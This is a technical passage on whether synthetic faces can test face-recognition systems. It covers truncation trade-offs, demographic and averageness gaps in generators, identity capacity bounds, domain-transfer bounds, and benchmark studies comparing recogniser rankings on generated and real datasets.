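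Truncation is a common way to keep a GAN's images plausible, and it works like a tighter parameter limit. It pulls every latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 1 the code stays the same, and as ψ falls towards 0 every image approaches the same average image. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) tested this with StyleGAN2 models of digits, clothes, and animals and vehicles. For each setting, two annotators judged whether each of 25 failing images was a valid example of its original class, so a single question covered both validity and label preservation. The table gives the share they accepted, then the average perceptual distance between the accepted images, which measures variety.

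| Images | No truncation | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44%, 0.194 | 80%, 0.152 | 68%, 0.143 |
| Clothes | 92%, 0.240 | 96%, 0.166 | 100%, 0.170 |
| Animals and vehicles | 52%, 0.424 | 68%, 0.383 | 64%, 0.338 |

Moderate truncation made more of the images acceptable, but it reduced variety by 10% to 31% at ψ = 0.6. Each setting had just 25 images, so only the improvement for digits is hard to explain by chance. The loss of variety is a serious drawback for a face test, because truncation makes unusual images rarer.

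Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, studied how far to move an image's code. Their program, LATTE, encodes an image and moves its code part of the way towards the code of an image from another class, along a path divided into ten equal steps. Moving further changed the classifier's answer more often, but the gains levelled off after three or four steps while the images continued to drift from their originals. For large photographs, the average drift was 0.07 after three steps and stayed below 0.18 after five. For handwritten digits, it rose from 0.11 to about 0.29.

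Duan and colleagues measured drift as the cosine distance between embeddings from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and did not ask people to rate the images. They counted any changed answer as a failure, but cautioned that these changes are not definite errors. An 8 that is moved towards a 9 eventually becomes a 9, and a classifier that then answers "9" is right. The results support stopping after a few steps, but a DINOv2 distance cannot show when the correct label changes. The same would apply to moving one person's face towards another's.

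### Faces that the generator rarely makes

A test set can contain only plausible, correctly labelled faces and still leave out the people on whom the recogniser fails. Simulators inherit the gaps in their scans, such as the bias towards white faces and the lack of beards. A small set of scans can also miss rare features. If one person in a thousand has a certain skin mark, the chance that 200 scans contain no example is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The chance that FLAME's 3,800 scans miss an equally rare head shape is about 2%. Even if the scans include that shape, it may contribute little to the 30 shape components that Ruiz and colleagues varied, because these describe the largest differences across all the scans.

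Learned generators inherit the gaps in their training photographs. StyleGAN2 learned mostly from photographs of White people. The British Psychological Society's *AI faces seem realer than real* describes an analysis in which people judged StyleGAN2's White faces to be human more often than they did real White faces, but its non-White faces had no such advantage. A tester who uses StyleGAN2 to compare error rates between racial groups may therefore be comparing images that differ in realism.

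Generated faces may also be too typical. Psychologists describe faces as points in a "face-space", where similar faces lie close together, with typical ones near the centre and distinctive ones further out. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained to recognise faces placed generated faces closer to the centre than real ones.

This measurement alone could reflect a quirk of the networks, but some evidence from people supports it. Super-recognisers were more likely to judge a face as generated if it was closer to the centre, while other participants showed no such pattern. The cue gave super-recognisers only a small advantage, as they were right 57.3% of the time and the others 50.7% (Dolan, 2026, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*).

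The finding may not hold for all generators or all groups of people. Dolan reports that the real faces were all White, and the security company Bitdefender names StyleGAN2 as the generator. According to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), the researchers also removed images with obvious flaws before the test. If flaws are more common in unusual faces, this screening could have made the remaining faces more average.

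Other evidence is mixed on how typical generated faces are. Ivory and Nightingale (2026) cite evidence that synthetic faces vary less in shape than real ones, and suggest that generators may draw on a reduced or denser part of face-space. But in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, participants remembered generated faces better than real ones, although typical faces are usually harder to remember. Averageness is therefore a reasonable concern for StyleGAN2's White faces, but it has not been established for all generated faces.

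Even a modest pull towards the average would make rare faces much rarer. If a facial measurement follows a normal distribution, about one person in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a generator shrinks all differences from the mean by 20%, as truncation with ψ = 0.8 would if the measurement changed in proportion to the code, only about one generated face in 5,700 lies that far out. A sample of 10,000 generated faces would then contain about two such faces instead of 27. If the recogniser failed on one in ten such faces, the test would probably record no failures among them.

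Typical faces could also make a recogniser look worse than it is. They have more close neighbours in face-space, so the recogniser may confuse them with one another more often than it confuses real people. A set of overly average faces could therefore exaggerate false matches while hiding failures caused by distinctive features.

More capable generators won't necessarily fill these gaps. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* suggests that ChatGPT's image generator is probably better at reproducing famous people because its training data contain more faces like theirs. If that is right, people whose faces are rare in the training photographs will benefit least from improvements in realism. A tester can check for gaps by having people label a random sample of the generated faces for age, skin tone, facial hair and other attributes, then comparing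 each group's share of the sample with its expected share of the system's users. If a group is underrepresented, the tester can generate more faces from that group, provided the generator can make them convincingly.

### How many different people can a generator make?

A million generated images may show far fewer than a million distinguishable people. In *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, Boddeti and colleagues (2023) estimated an upper bound on how many distinguishable people a model can generate. They used a cap on a sphere to approximate the region of embedding space that all the generated faces occupy, and a smaller cap to approximate the region that one person's images occupy. The bound is the area of the large cap divided by the area of the small one.

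With an ArcFace recogniser, the upper bound on the number of distinct people StyleGAN3 can generate was 1.43 million at a false match rate of 0.1%, 17,960 at 1% and 562 at 10%. A looser threshold accepts more pairs as the same person, so fewer people remain distinct. The paper's abstract and the survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) both reverse this relationship, contradicting the figures. For DCFace, a diffusion model that can generate multiple images of a chosen identity, the bound at 0.1% was 11,900. The survey reports that DCFace has generated 20,000 identities, so by this standard they cannot all be distinct.

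These limits depend on the recogniser as well as the generator. Razeghi (2026), in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification*, makes this explicit by defining the capacity of the two together. A set of generated people counts as distinguishable if two conditions hold:

- For every person, two random images match with a probability of at least 1 − ε₁.
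- For every two people, a random image of each fails to match with a probability of at least 1 − ε₂.

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates the tester will tolerate. The capacity is the size of the largest such set. Changing the recogniser or its threshold changes the capacity, even if the generator and its images stay the same.

Variation between images of one person also uses up space. Suppose each person's embeddings fill a cap that extends an angle ρ from its centre, and the tester tolerates no errors. With a decision threshold of τ, the centres of any two people's caps must be at least

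arccos(τ) + 2ρ

apart. At the threshold of 0.298 from Ruiz and colleagues' experiments, arccos(τ) is 72.7°. If ρ is 5°, the centres must be 82.7° apart, which is less than a right angle, so the possible number of people can grow exponentially with the length of the embedding vector. If ρ is 10°, they must be 92.7° apart, and no more than 22 directions can be that far from one another, however long the vector is. Real systems tolerate some errors and can therefore distinguish many more people, but the example shows how sensitive the count is to changes in pose and lighting.

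We also can't infer much about a random set of people from an upper bound on the best possible set. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs. A recogniser that falsely matches 0.1% of them will confuse about 500 pairs, even though the bound for StyleGAN3 at that rate is over a million people. A tester who wants a set of distinct people therefore has to select them. Selecting them with the recogniser under test would remove the pairs that could reveal its false matches, so the selection should be based on human judgements or, in a simulator, on differences in 3D shape and colour that people can see.

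## Do failures on generated faces predict failures on real ones?

Even if people accept a generated pair as two pictures of one person, a recogniser may fail on it for a reason that never arises with photographs. Whether this matters depends on whether the tester wants to rank recognisers from best to worst, estimate their error rates on photographs, or find the conditions in which they fail, such as a particular head angle.

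Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose that on 1,000 real pairs, recogniser A makes 10 errors and recogniser B makes 20, and all the errors involve turned heads. On 1,000 generated pairs, they make the same numbers of errors, but all in dim light. The generated test reproduces the ranking and the error rates exactly, but a developer who relied on it would try to improve performance in dim light instead of on turned heads.

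### What transfer requires

Ruiz and colleagues assume that every simulator setting corresponds to some real condition, so that a simulated head turned 60° stands for a real head turned 60°. Let L_gen be the recogniser's loss on a generated pair and L_real its loss on a real pair under the corresponding conditions. For failures to transfer, they require

P( |L_gen − L_real| < ε ) > θ,

where ε is small and θ is close to 1. The two losses must nearly always be close together. Ruiz and colleagues call this a moderately strong assumption.

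Even when the losses on generated pairs and their corresponding real pairs differ by less than ε, a narrow failure may not transfer to real faces. Suppose that a recogniser fails when the loss exceeds 0.702 and that ε is 0.04. A generated pair with a loss of 0.75 then corresponds to real pairs with losses above 0.71, which also fail. But a generated pair with a loss of 0.71 could correspond to a real pair with a loss of 0.68, which the recogniser accepts. The policy-gradient search stops at the first failure, so it may return many narrow failures. A tester could let it run until the loss exceeds the threshold by at least ε.

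The losses also have to agree at the settings that cause failures. If one setting in 1,000 causes a failure and the losses agree at 99% of settings, every failure could still lie in the 1% where they disagree.

### A bound that allows almost any error rate

Ruiz and colleagues relate the two error rates through a bound that Shai Ben-David and others proved for a similar problem, in which a model learns from one kind of data and then has to work on another. In simplified notation, it is

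e_real ≤ e_gen + d + m.

Here e_real and e_gen are the error rates on real and generated images, and m is the share of images whose correct label would differ between the two domains. Ruiz and colleagues expect m to be small. The term d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all possible sets of images, between the probability that a real image belongs to the set and the probability that a generated one does.

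Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, proves the bound in two steps, using an intermediate error rate, e_mid. This is the recogniser's error rate on generated images when its answers are marked by the real domain's labels. e_real and e_mid use the same labels on different images. The images that the recogniser gets wrong under those labels form one set, so the two rates differ by at most d. e_mid and e_gen use the same images with different labels, so they differ by at most m.

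If the generator's images never coincide with real photographs, the set of all its images has probability 1 among generated faces and 0 among real ones. Then d is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100% on real faces, however well the recogniser does on generated ones.

The accuracy of a detector that tells real faces from generated ones sets a minimum for d. On an equal mix of the two, no detector can be right more than (1 + d)/2 of the time, so 99% accuracy means d is at least 0.98. Rendered faces without hair are probably at least that easy to detect. If the error rate on generated faces were 0.1%, the bound would then allow an error rate of up to 98.1% on real ones. Guaranteeing a real error rate below 1% would require d to be below 0.009, so that even the best possible detector would be right less than 50.45% of the time.

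Swapping the two domains gives a lower limit, e_real ≥ e_gen − d − m, which is just as uninformative when d is close to 1. The bound also applies to average error rates, but Ruiz and colleagues note that their search returns individual faces.

Failures may still transfer when the bound is useless, because the distance d counts every difference between the domains, including those that don't affect the recogniser. For example, if a generator put the same faint pattern in one corner of every image, d would be 1 even if the recogniser cropped that corner away. Only experiments can show how much the differences affect the recogniser.

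### Recovering a weakness planted in training

Ruiz and colleagues gave each of two networks a known weakness and checked whether simulated faces would reveal it. They used the face-fitting program DECA to estimate the yaw of each photograph in CASIA WebFace, on a scale where −1 and 1 are full profiles. They trained one network without the photographs below −0.5 and the other without those above 0.5, which left about 440,000 and 449,000 photographs respectively, compared with 491,000 for a normal network.

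They then ran their yaw sweep on all three networks. The table shows the area between the normal network's similarity curve and each weakened network's curve, and only the relative sizes of these areas matter.

| Yaw of the simulated face | Network without negative profiles | Network without positive profiles |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 8.69 | 2.71 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.76 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4.68 | 8.46 |

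Each network fell furthest behind on the side missing from its training photographs. Rendered faces therefore revealed a weakness that came from real photographs, even without hair or fine skin detail. This is good evidence that a simulator can reveal a large weakness in how a network handles pose.

The result is less clear at full positive profile, where the network trained without positive profiles scored 0.16 below the normal one, but the network trained without negative profiles also scored 0.10 below it. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the weakened networks' generally lower scores to their smaller training sets. That does not explain why the network without positive profiles, which had lost nearly as many photographs as the other, scored only 0.01 below normal at full negative profile. The unexpected 0.10 drop might be a real side effect of the missing photographs, or it might be caused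 by the rendered faces.

Ruiz and colleagues tested the networks across a range of head angles only on simulated faces. They inferred that the networks are also weak on real turned heads because the training data has a gap at those angles. The inference is reasonable, since networks trained on photographs do tend to fail at angles missing from their training data, but a test on photographs of turned heads could settle the question.

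### The same pattern in photographs

Kortylewski and colleagues observed this when they repeated two of their simulated experiments with photographs of 30 people from Multi-PIE, a set of laboratory photographs labelled by camera angle and flash.

In one test, AlexNet and VGG-16 were trained on frontal faces and faces turned 45° to either side, then tested on the same people at other angles under a slightly different flash. As with rendered faces, VGG-16 did much better than AlexNet between the trained angles, and the accuracy of both dropped sharply beyond 45°. In the other test, AlexNet was trained on every head angle with light from one side only, and it still recognised the faces well when the light came from the other side. This result is particularly useful because the simulated test had no hard shadows.

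Kortylewski and colleagues present these experiments as a proof of concept, not as evidence that all their findings carry over exactly. They trained and tested each network on the same kind of image, either photographs or renderings. The experiments therefore show that gaps in training data have similar effects in both domains, but not that a single trained network fails on the same poses in both, which someone testing a commercial recogniser needs to know.

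### Why shape and colour are harder to check

The search's most striking failures involved unusual combinations of facial shape and colour, which Ruiz and colleagues did not check on real faces. They describe such checks as the most challenging part of this kind of research. Pose was the easiest attribute to start with because software can estimate it from a photograph, it means the same thing for generated and real faces, and it can be described with only a few numbers.

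Finding a real person who matches a simulated face on 60 coefficients is practically impossible. The average face has more close neighbours than any other, but if real faces follow the model's normal distribution, the chance that a random person lies within half a standard deviation of it on every coefficient is still only 0.383⁶⁰, or about one in 10²⁵.

However, the test may not need real people who exactly match the simulated faces. Failures clustered among faces with unusual third and fourth shape components, such as a tucked-in jaw. About one person in 54 should lie between one and two standard deviations above the mean on both components. A tester could check whether a recogniser fails to match frontal and profile photographs of these people more often than it does for everyone else. Estimating the components from photographs would introduce errors, but the comparison would still test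 the proposed explanation.

### A generated copy of a real test set

A more direct check is to run the same recognisers on a real test and a generated imitation of it. *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2021) does this with Multi-PIE and Syn-Multi-PIE, an imitation generated with StyleGAN2.

To find the controls, they searched W space for codes that reproduced Multi-PIE photographs. They then fitted boundaries as in InterFaceGAN, but used the photographs' own labels for pose, lighting and expression instead of a classifier's scores. They set the size of each edit to the average distance between the real photographs' codes and the boundary, so the step sizes were based on real variation instead of being chosen by eye.

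The program generated each new person from a random code, then turned the face to the front, evened out its lighting and gave it a neutral expression. It rejected any face whose embedding was too close to an earlier one's, and used the controls to edit the rest.

Colbois and colleagues tested six recognisers on 64 real people and 64 generated ones. Each comparison paired a neutral reference image with one that differed in lighting, expression or pose. The table shows false non-match rates at a false match rate of 0.1%, first for real photographs and then for generated faces. The first two recognisers use older, hand-designed image features, and the others are neural networks.

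| Recogniser | Lighting | Expression | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor graph | 42%, 43% | 46%, 46% | 66%, 67% |
| Gabor pattern histograms | 43%, 30% | 42%, 38% | 72%, 67% |
| ArcFace | 11%, 12% | 30%, 25% | 55%, 51% |
| ArcFace retrained on VGGFace2 | 8%, 10% | 16%, 44% | 40%, 47% |
| Inception-ResNet v1 | 5%, 9% | 14%, 50% | 50%, 47% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 7%, 8% | 15%, 45% | 26%, 44% |

Twelve of the 18 generated results are within 5 percentage points of the real ones. Three of the other six have very large errors, all for expression.

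Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the generated test preserves the order of the recognisers. For n recognisers it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between a recogniser's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. For lighting, four recognisers each move one place, so Σ dᵢ² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. For pose ρ is about 0.97. For expression it is −0.37, because Inception-ResNet v1 moves from best to worst. Six recognisers are too few for precise estimates, but a tester choosing one to cope with changes of expression would clearly have been misled.

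Errors on generated faces also did not always predict which condition was hardest on real ones. Pose caused the most errors for all six recognisers on real photographs, but expression caused slightly more errors than pose for both Inception-ResNets on generated faces.

Colbois and colleagues consider two explanations. The expression edits may have been too strong, since all four neural networks gave same-person pairs lower average similarities than in the real expression test. But the edited faces still looked like the same people to the researchers, so they favour the second explanation, that the generated people vary too little. If different people look too alike, the threshold has to rise to keep false matches at 0.1%, and the recogniser then rejects more same-person pairs. The researchers did not ask human raters to judge the pairs, so it is uncertain how much each explanation contributes.

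### One recogniser can transfer better than another

The domain gap also affects some recognisers more than others. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, tested two recognisers on a digital police line-up. Each had to match an unconstrained picture of a person to one of six faces, with the other five taken from the most similar people in the collection. The generated faces came from commercial software that combines rendering with a neural generator, and the real ones came from CASIA WebFace.

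FaceNet picked the right person in 75.5% of generated line-ups and 73.1% of real ones. ArcFace scored 95.6% and 82.7%. The ranking is the same in both domains, but ArcFace's error rate was only 4.4% on generated faces, compared with 17.3% on photographs. Norman and colleagues suggest that ArcFace's developers removed noisy images from its training data, which would make it better suited to clean pictures.

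Norman and colleagues also blurred, compressed and otherwise degraded the pictures to be matched. Accuracy often fell at different rates for real and generated faces, so they made a lookup table that adjusts the amount of each degradation applied to the generated faces until the accuracies agree. The adjusted curves match the real ones well, but only because the team fitted them to the real results. A proper test would be to use the table to predict results for a recogniser that wasn't used to make it.

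### Ranking 24 recognisers

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, testing 24 recognisers on 12 generated sets and 7 real ones, including Labeled Faces in the Wild and sets that focus on pose or age. From each generated set they drew 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs.

The recognisers were ranked by four error measures. One is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The other three are the false non-match rates at thresholds that allow false match rates of 1%, 0.1% and zero. For eight of the generated sets, the table shows the rank correlations with the real sets, averaged over the real sets. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a measure of the domain gap, for five of the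 real sets.

| Generated set | Rank correlation, average of the four measures | Rank correlation at zero false matches | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.87 | 0.79 | 32–64 |
| Vec2Face | 0.87 | 0.77 | 52–92 |
| DCFace | 0.77 | 0.67 | 37–68 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 | 0.59 | 26–58 |
| SynFace | 0.61 | 0.49 | 125–197 |
| Langevin-DisCo | 0.40 | 0.29 | 61–112 |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.03 | 0.09 | 122–182 |
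| ControlFace10k | −0.52 | −0.56 | 230–352 |

Results on MorphFace, made with the 3D-guided diffusion model of the same name, and Vec2Face, made with a GAN, agreed with results on the real sets about as well as results on the real sets agreed with one another. This is strong evidence that some generated sets can be used to rank recognisers. The evidence for MorphFace is slightly cleaner, because two of the 24 recognisers had been trained on faces from Vec2Face's generator. The 24 range from leading networks to much weaker ones, which makes them easier to rank than two similar products.

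Only the bottom two sets in the table were designed for evaluation. In Syn-Multi-PIE, the same-person and different-person scores overlapped by nearly the same amount whether the recogniser was good or bad. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that some pairs were too varied for any recogniser to match and others were too easy. For example, if every recogniser fails on 10% of pairs and succeeds on 85%, only the remaining 5% can separate good recognisers from bad ones.

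This does not contradict the original study's good results for pose and lighting. Colbois and colleagues compared their set with Multi-PIE, the collection it imitates, one condition at a time. The 2026 study mixed the conditions and did not include Multi-PIE among its real sets.

Syn-Multi-PIE had looked promising because its score distributions were plausible. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) tested it with one recogniser and found average similarities of 0.537 for pairs of the same person and 0.119 for pairs of different people. They judged it the best of three sets made for evaluation. The later result shows why a generated set needs testing with many recognisers before anyone uses it to rank them.

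### What went wrong with ControlFace10k

Nzalasse, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *SIG*, made ControlFace10k by prompting the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. Each prompt blends three names to suggest a new person and specifies race, gender and age. A reference drawing of head positions guides the pose. The set contains left, frontal and right views of each of 3,336 synthetic people, with equal numbers from four racial groups and three ages.

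Nzalasse and colleagues used two recognisers to measure how similar frontal images of different generated people were to each other, and did the same with images of different real people. The two sets of scores largely overlapped, although the generated people tended to look slightly more alike. They took this as evidence that the generated images were useful for evaluating recognisers, but they did not check whether these images ranked recognisers in the same order as real photographs do.

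*Beyond Real Faces* reports a far worse problem, with an average similarity of 0.667 between two images of one person and 0.624 between images of two people. In MorphFace, the averages were 0.436 and 0.008. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the recogniser rejected 99.9% of same-person pairs, so the set could hardly test recognition.

These findings are hard to reconcile, possibly because ControlFace10k's images are 512 by 512 pixels, while most other generated sets contain face crops of 112 by 112. If the experimenters did not crop the larger images in the same way, a recogniser might score all the faces as similar, which could partly explain the strongly negative rank correlation.

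### Why a small domain gap is not enough

FID compares two collections of images through the vectors that a neural network computes from them. Let μ_r and μ_g be the average vectors of the real and generated images, and Σ_r and Σ_g their covariance matrices, which describe how the vectors spread around those averages. Then

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ ),

where Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With a single number in place of each vector, this reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used a network trained on faces, so their values are not comparable with ordinary FID scores from a network trained on everyday objects.

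They conclude that a low FID is necessary for a good test set but not sufficient. The two sets with the best agreement both had fairly low FIDs, and sets with very high FIDs did worse. But CemiFace ranked the recognisers less well than MorphFace, even though its FID was lower against every real set.

This can happen because the FID formula uses no information about which images show the same person. If someone shuffled all the names in a real test set, the images would be unchanged, so the FID between the original and shuffled sets would be exactly zero, but nearly every "same person" pair would now show two different people. A generator that made realistic faces but let identity drift would have a milder version of this fault. FID also doesn't measure whether a set contains enough difficult pairs to separate one recogniser from another.

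The evidence that a low FID is necessary is weaker. SynFace had a much larger domain gap than Langevin-DisCo but still ranked the recognisers better. Among these 12 sets, a low FID seems necessary for the best agreement, but not for moderate agreement.

### Why error rates agree less than rankings

MorphFace and Vec2Face reproduced error rates much less accurately. The table shows the average absolute difference from the real sets, in percentage points.

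| Measure | MorphFace | Vec2Face |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Equal error rate | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| False non-match rate at 1% false matches | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| False non-match rate at 0.1% false matches | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| False non-match rate at zero false matches | 23.8 | 23.8 |

Even the differences in accuracy are large compared with a good recogniser's error rate. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, where leading systems misjudge about 0.2% of pairs, MorphFace's accuracy figures were off by 4.5 points on average. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the real sets differ in difficulty and no generated set could match them all.

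Agreement was weakest at zero false matches, for rankings as well as error rates, because that threshold depends on a single pair. With 3,000 pairs of different people, a false match rate of 1% allows 30 false matches and a rate of 0.1% allows three. To allow none, the threshold must be above the score of the most similar of these pairs. One accidental lookalike or mislabelled image can raise it and make the recogniser reject many same-person pairs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues also found signs that generated sets contain an unnatural number of such lookalikes.

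Real sets agreed no better with one another at zero false matches. Their average rank correlations were 0.58 to 0.78, compared with 0.79 for MorphFace. The threshold needed to avoid every false match also depends on the size of the test. It is far stricter for IJB-B, a real set with about 8 million comparisons, than for a set with 3,000 pairs. This probably helps explain why the generated sets' false non-match rates differed from IJB-B's by more than 55 percentage points.

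These generated sets can therefore help to choose a recogniser for passport gates and other systems that allow very few false matches, but they cannot predict its error rate. Biometric Update's *Synthetic face datasets show potential for biometrics benchmarking*, a news report on the study, adds that the sets would not replace tests with the intended users, cameras and surroundings.

### Do the same conditions cause the failures?

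The 2026 study tested rankings and error rates, but not whether generated faces can show which conditions cause failures. MorphFace and Vec2Face agreed well with all seven real sets, including those focused on extreme poses and large age gaps. This suggests they measure a general quality that helps a recogniser on every set. Borsukiewicz and colleagues leave pairs that target pose, age or covered faces to future work.

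Norman and colleagues varied such conditions, but only on generated faces. ArcFace's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.4% with dark glasses or masks and to 93.8% with larger head turns, but was 95.9% in low light. With all three combined, it fell to 88.4%. Without matching photographs, we can't tell whether real glasses cause a larger drop than real head turns.

The evidence is strongest for pose. Ruiz and colleagues recovered pose weaknesses they had planted, and Kortylewski and colleagues saw similar pose curves after training on photographs. For pose, recognisers ranked almost the same on Syn-Multi-PIE as on real faces, although Inception-ResNet v2's error was 44% on Syn-Multi-PIE and 26% on real faces. Syn-Multi-PIE results also transferred fairly well for lighting, but not for expression.

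A stronger test would run one trained recogniser on generated heads at the camera angles used in Multi-PIE, then on the real Multi-PIE photographs, and compare its accuracy at each angle. If accuracy fell at the same angle on both sets, the test on generated faces would have correctly predicted where the recogniser fails on real ones, even if the error rates differed.
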